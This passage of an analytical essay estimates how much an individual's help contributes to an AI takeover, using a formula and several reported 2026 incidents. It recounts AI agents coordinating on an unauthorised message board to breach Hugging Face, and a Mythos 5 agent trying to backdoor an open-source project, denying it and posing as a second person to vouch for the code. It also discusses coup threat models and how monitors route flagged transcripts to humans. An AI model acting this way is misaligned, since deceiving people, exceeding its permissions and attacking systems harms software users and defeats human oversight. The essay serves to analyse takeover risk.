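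METR's uncertainty went beyond that interval. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true rate of improvement at between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress, but also that further automation could make the estimate too low. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, so they would have to trust its judgement more than they should. An engineer could likewise write down which of his inputs come from records and which are guesses.

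### How much an AI still needs people

The three cases assume that machines can't yet do everything the AI wants from people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, explains why this could change. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to obey. With sufficiently advanced AI, a ruler could replace them all with systems loyal only to him. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and he could do without even his closest supporters.

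Forethought is writing about coups led by people, which it says would require AI far beyond today's. But an AI acting for itself could use the same machines, which would push *ρ* towards 1 for nearly every human helper. Forethought also describes a coup leader who relies on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims and later take power themselves. He would be helping them without knowing it, and they would stop needing him once he had succeeded.

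Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed human work. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept strict human oversight would probably fall behind competitors that gave it up, so people who resisted the change would lose their positions to people who did not.

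In this scenario there may be no conspiracy and no day on which an AI wins, so the formula is hard to apply. A manager who automates one department could still estimate how much he adds to the loss of human influence over a fixed period. But he might be highly replaceable, since competition would push any successor towards the same decision.

#### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human accomplices. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart during the test, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. In its report, OpenAI warned of agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed".

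In the past, anyone who wanted to get inside an organisation like Hugging Face might have looked for an employee to bribe, but these agents needed no one's consent. An employee considering a bribe for this kind of work should now take into account that a machine might do it if he refuses.

The people who set up the test contributed unknowingly, which makes them helpers in the broad sense used here. A security manager quoted by TechCentral.ie said that researchers had in effect triggered the incident by setting the agents about 200 impossible tasks. Gold reports in *What went wrong* that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the test environment was not completely cut off from the network.

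The incident is weak evidence about whether an AI could take and hold power alone against governments that are fighting back. The agents were only trying to do well in a test, and breaking into one company is far easier.

#### The maintainer who refused

The software maintainer's case, which AISI recorded during a test, turned out differently because the agent needed a person to agree. The agent was running Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work. It spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and offer to improve. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) recounts that a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and posed as a second person to vouch for its own work. The maintainer, who decided what went into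 the software, rejected the code.

The agent could invent a supporter instead of recruiting one, but it could not invent the maintainer's approval. In the formula, *ρ* was close to 1 for a supporter in the discussion and much lower for the maintainer, who had authority over the code.

The case also shows why the definition of success matters. The agent wrongly believed that getting its code accepted would help it complete the exercise. The maintainer's approval would not have made the agent more likely to complete it, but could have harmed anyone who later installed the software. If he had known this, he could have truthfully said that his help would not let the agent succeed, but he would still have had a strong reason to refuse.

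AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the models' usual protections against cyber misuse. It ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, but warned against treating these as 19 separate breaches, because one Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of them. It found no resulting harm. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* quotes AISI as saying that it had never seen unprompted deception of a real person this severe.

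A later AISI investigation suggests that people can't rely on such a model to stop itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

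One refusal in a test is a small sample, and the next maintainer might be busy or careless. Still, the maintainer was able to stop an agent that had worked for 34 hours because the project had given the decision to a person. So *ρ* depends on how people arrange their institutions as well as on how capable AI becomes.

#### AI research at Anthropic

Human helpers might lose their importance soonest in AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much of this work AI does and how well people oversee it. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction.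 It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

METR's findings support the same conclusion. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's speed. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

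Even with automation, some people at Anthropic are harder to replace than others. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires after early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The company was growing fast and still hired more technical staff overall, but its managers had begun to look for judgement and independence more than particular technical skills.

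The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits how fast Anthropic can use the code Claude writes. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

Speeding up one part of a job makes the rest a larger share of the total time. Suppose a program takes nine days to write and one day to check. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job takes 1.9 days, and checking is more than half of it. A reviewer who takes an extra day now lengthens the job by 53%, compared with 10% before.

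Anthropic's oversight figures show how few decisions may reach a person. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. Automatic monitors checked all their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. The staff who judged those 50 did a large share of the company's human oversight, even though this was a tiny share of its total work.

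Approvers may not stay important. A bottleneck costs money, which gives a company a reason to let AI take over the checking too. The figures also come from one company, and they describe ordinary research rather than a conflict.

### How a contribution can rise and then fall

While AI systems are weak, no helper can add much, because an attempt to take power would fail anyway. If the systems become strong enough for a close contest, some people's help may matter a great deal. Once machines can do nearly everything, most human help will again matter little. The table applies this pattern to the engineer and the approver. Their values of *g* stay at 0.05 and 0.5, and the other inputs are again illustrative.

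| Stage | *s* | Engineer's *ρ* | Engineer's contribution | Approver's *ρ* | Approver's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI too weak to win except by luck | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0025% | 0.1 | 0.045% |
| Close contest | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 3.5% |
| AI needs people for very little | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.00005% | 0.99 | 0.005% |

The engineer's contribution falls by a factor of 2,000 between the last two stages, and the approver's by a factor of 700. But if four billion people would die, a contribution of 0.00005% still amounts to 2,000 expected deaths.

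Someone who receives an offer may not know which stage the AI has reached, but if it gives up something valuable to get his help, it has probably not reached the last one.

Some acts also bring the last stage closer. Suppose an approver agrees to let an AI make his future decisions. He has helped with one decision and also made sure that nobody in his position can refuse the next one. An estimate limited to the first decision would miss most of what he did.

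Helpers also have a selfish reason to care about this. Redwood Research mentions that an AI might kill fewer people during a takeover to keep human allies for a transitional period. If that is its only reason for sparing them, it will have no reason to spare them once it no longer needs allies.

### Estimates that suit the person making them

A low answer is worth a million dollars to the engineer, and he chooses the inputs himself. Suppose he cuts each of the three to a third of its honest value, setting *s* at 0.033 instead of 0.1, *g* at 0.017 instead of 0.05, and the chance that nobody would replace him at 6.7% instead of 20%. None of these looks absurd, but together they cut his estimated contribution by a factor of 27, from 0.1% to less than 0.004%.

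People can badly misjudge their own work even without a bribe. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so we can't infer the effect of current ones from it, but it shows that a person can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

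METR met the problem again at Anthropic, where staff in informal polls reported being around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a faster employee may spend more time waiting for somebody else. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

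These examples of poor estimates don't show that self-interest caused the errors. The excuse depends on a low estimate, but the subjects in the experiments by Falk and colleagues overestimated their chance of being decisive. However, their reward was small, and nobody was trying to convince them that they were powerless. The engineer faces a much larger temptation, and the AI would benefit from his low estimate.

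He can guard against this by first estimating the inputs for a colleague in the same job who has received no offer, then applying them to himself. If he thinks the colleague's refusal would matter but his own would not, he should be able to point to a difference between their jobs. He should also write down what would change his mind about each input, because it is easy to demand strong evidence for a high figure and accept a low one on the AI's word.

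The engineer can also work backwards from the answer he wants. With *s* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.05, the expected deaths from his help fall below one only if the chance that nobody would replace him is less than 1 in 20 million. A colleague's promise to take the offer can't make him anywhere near that certain of being replaced. Even if his original estimate was a thousand times too high, his help would still cause an expected 4,000 deaths.
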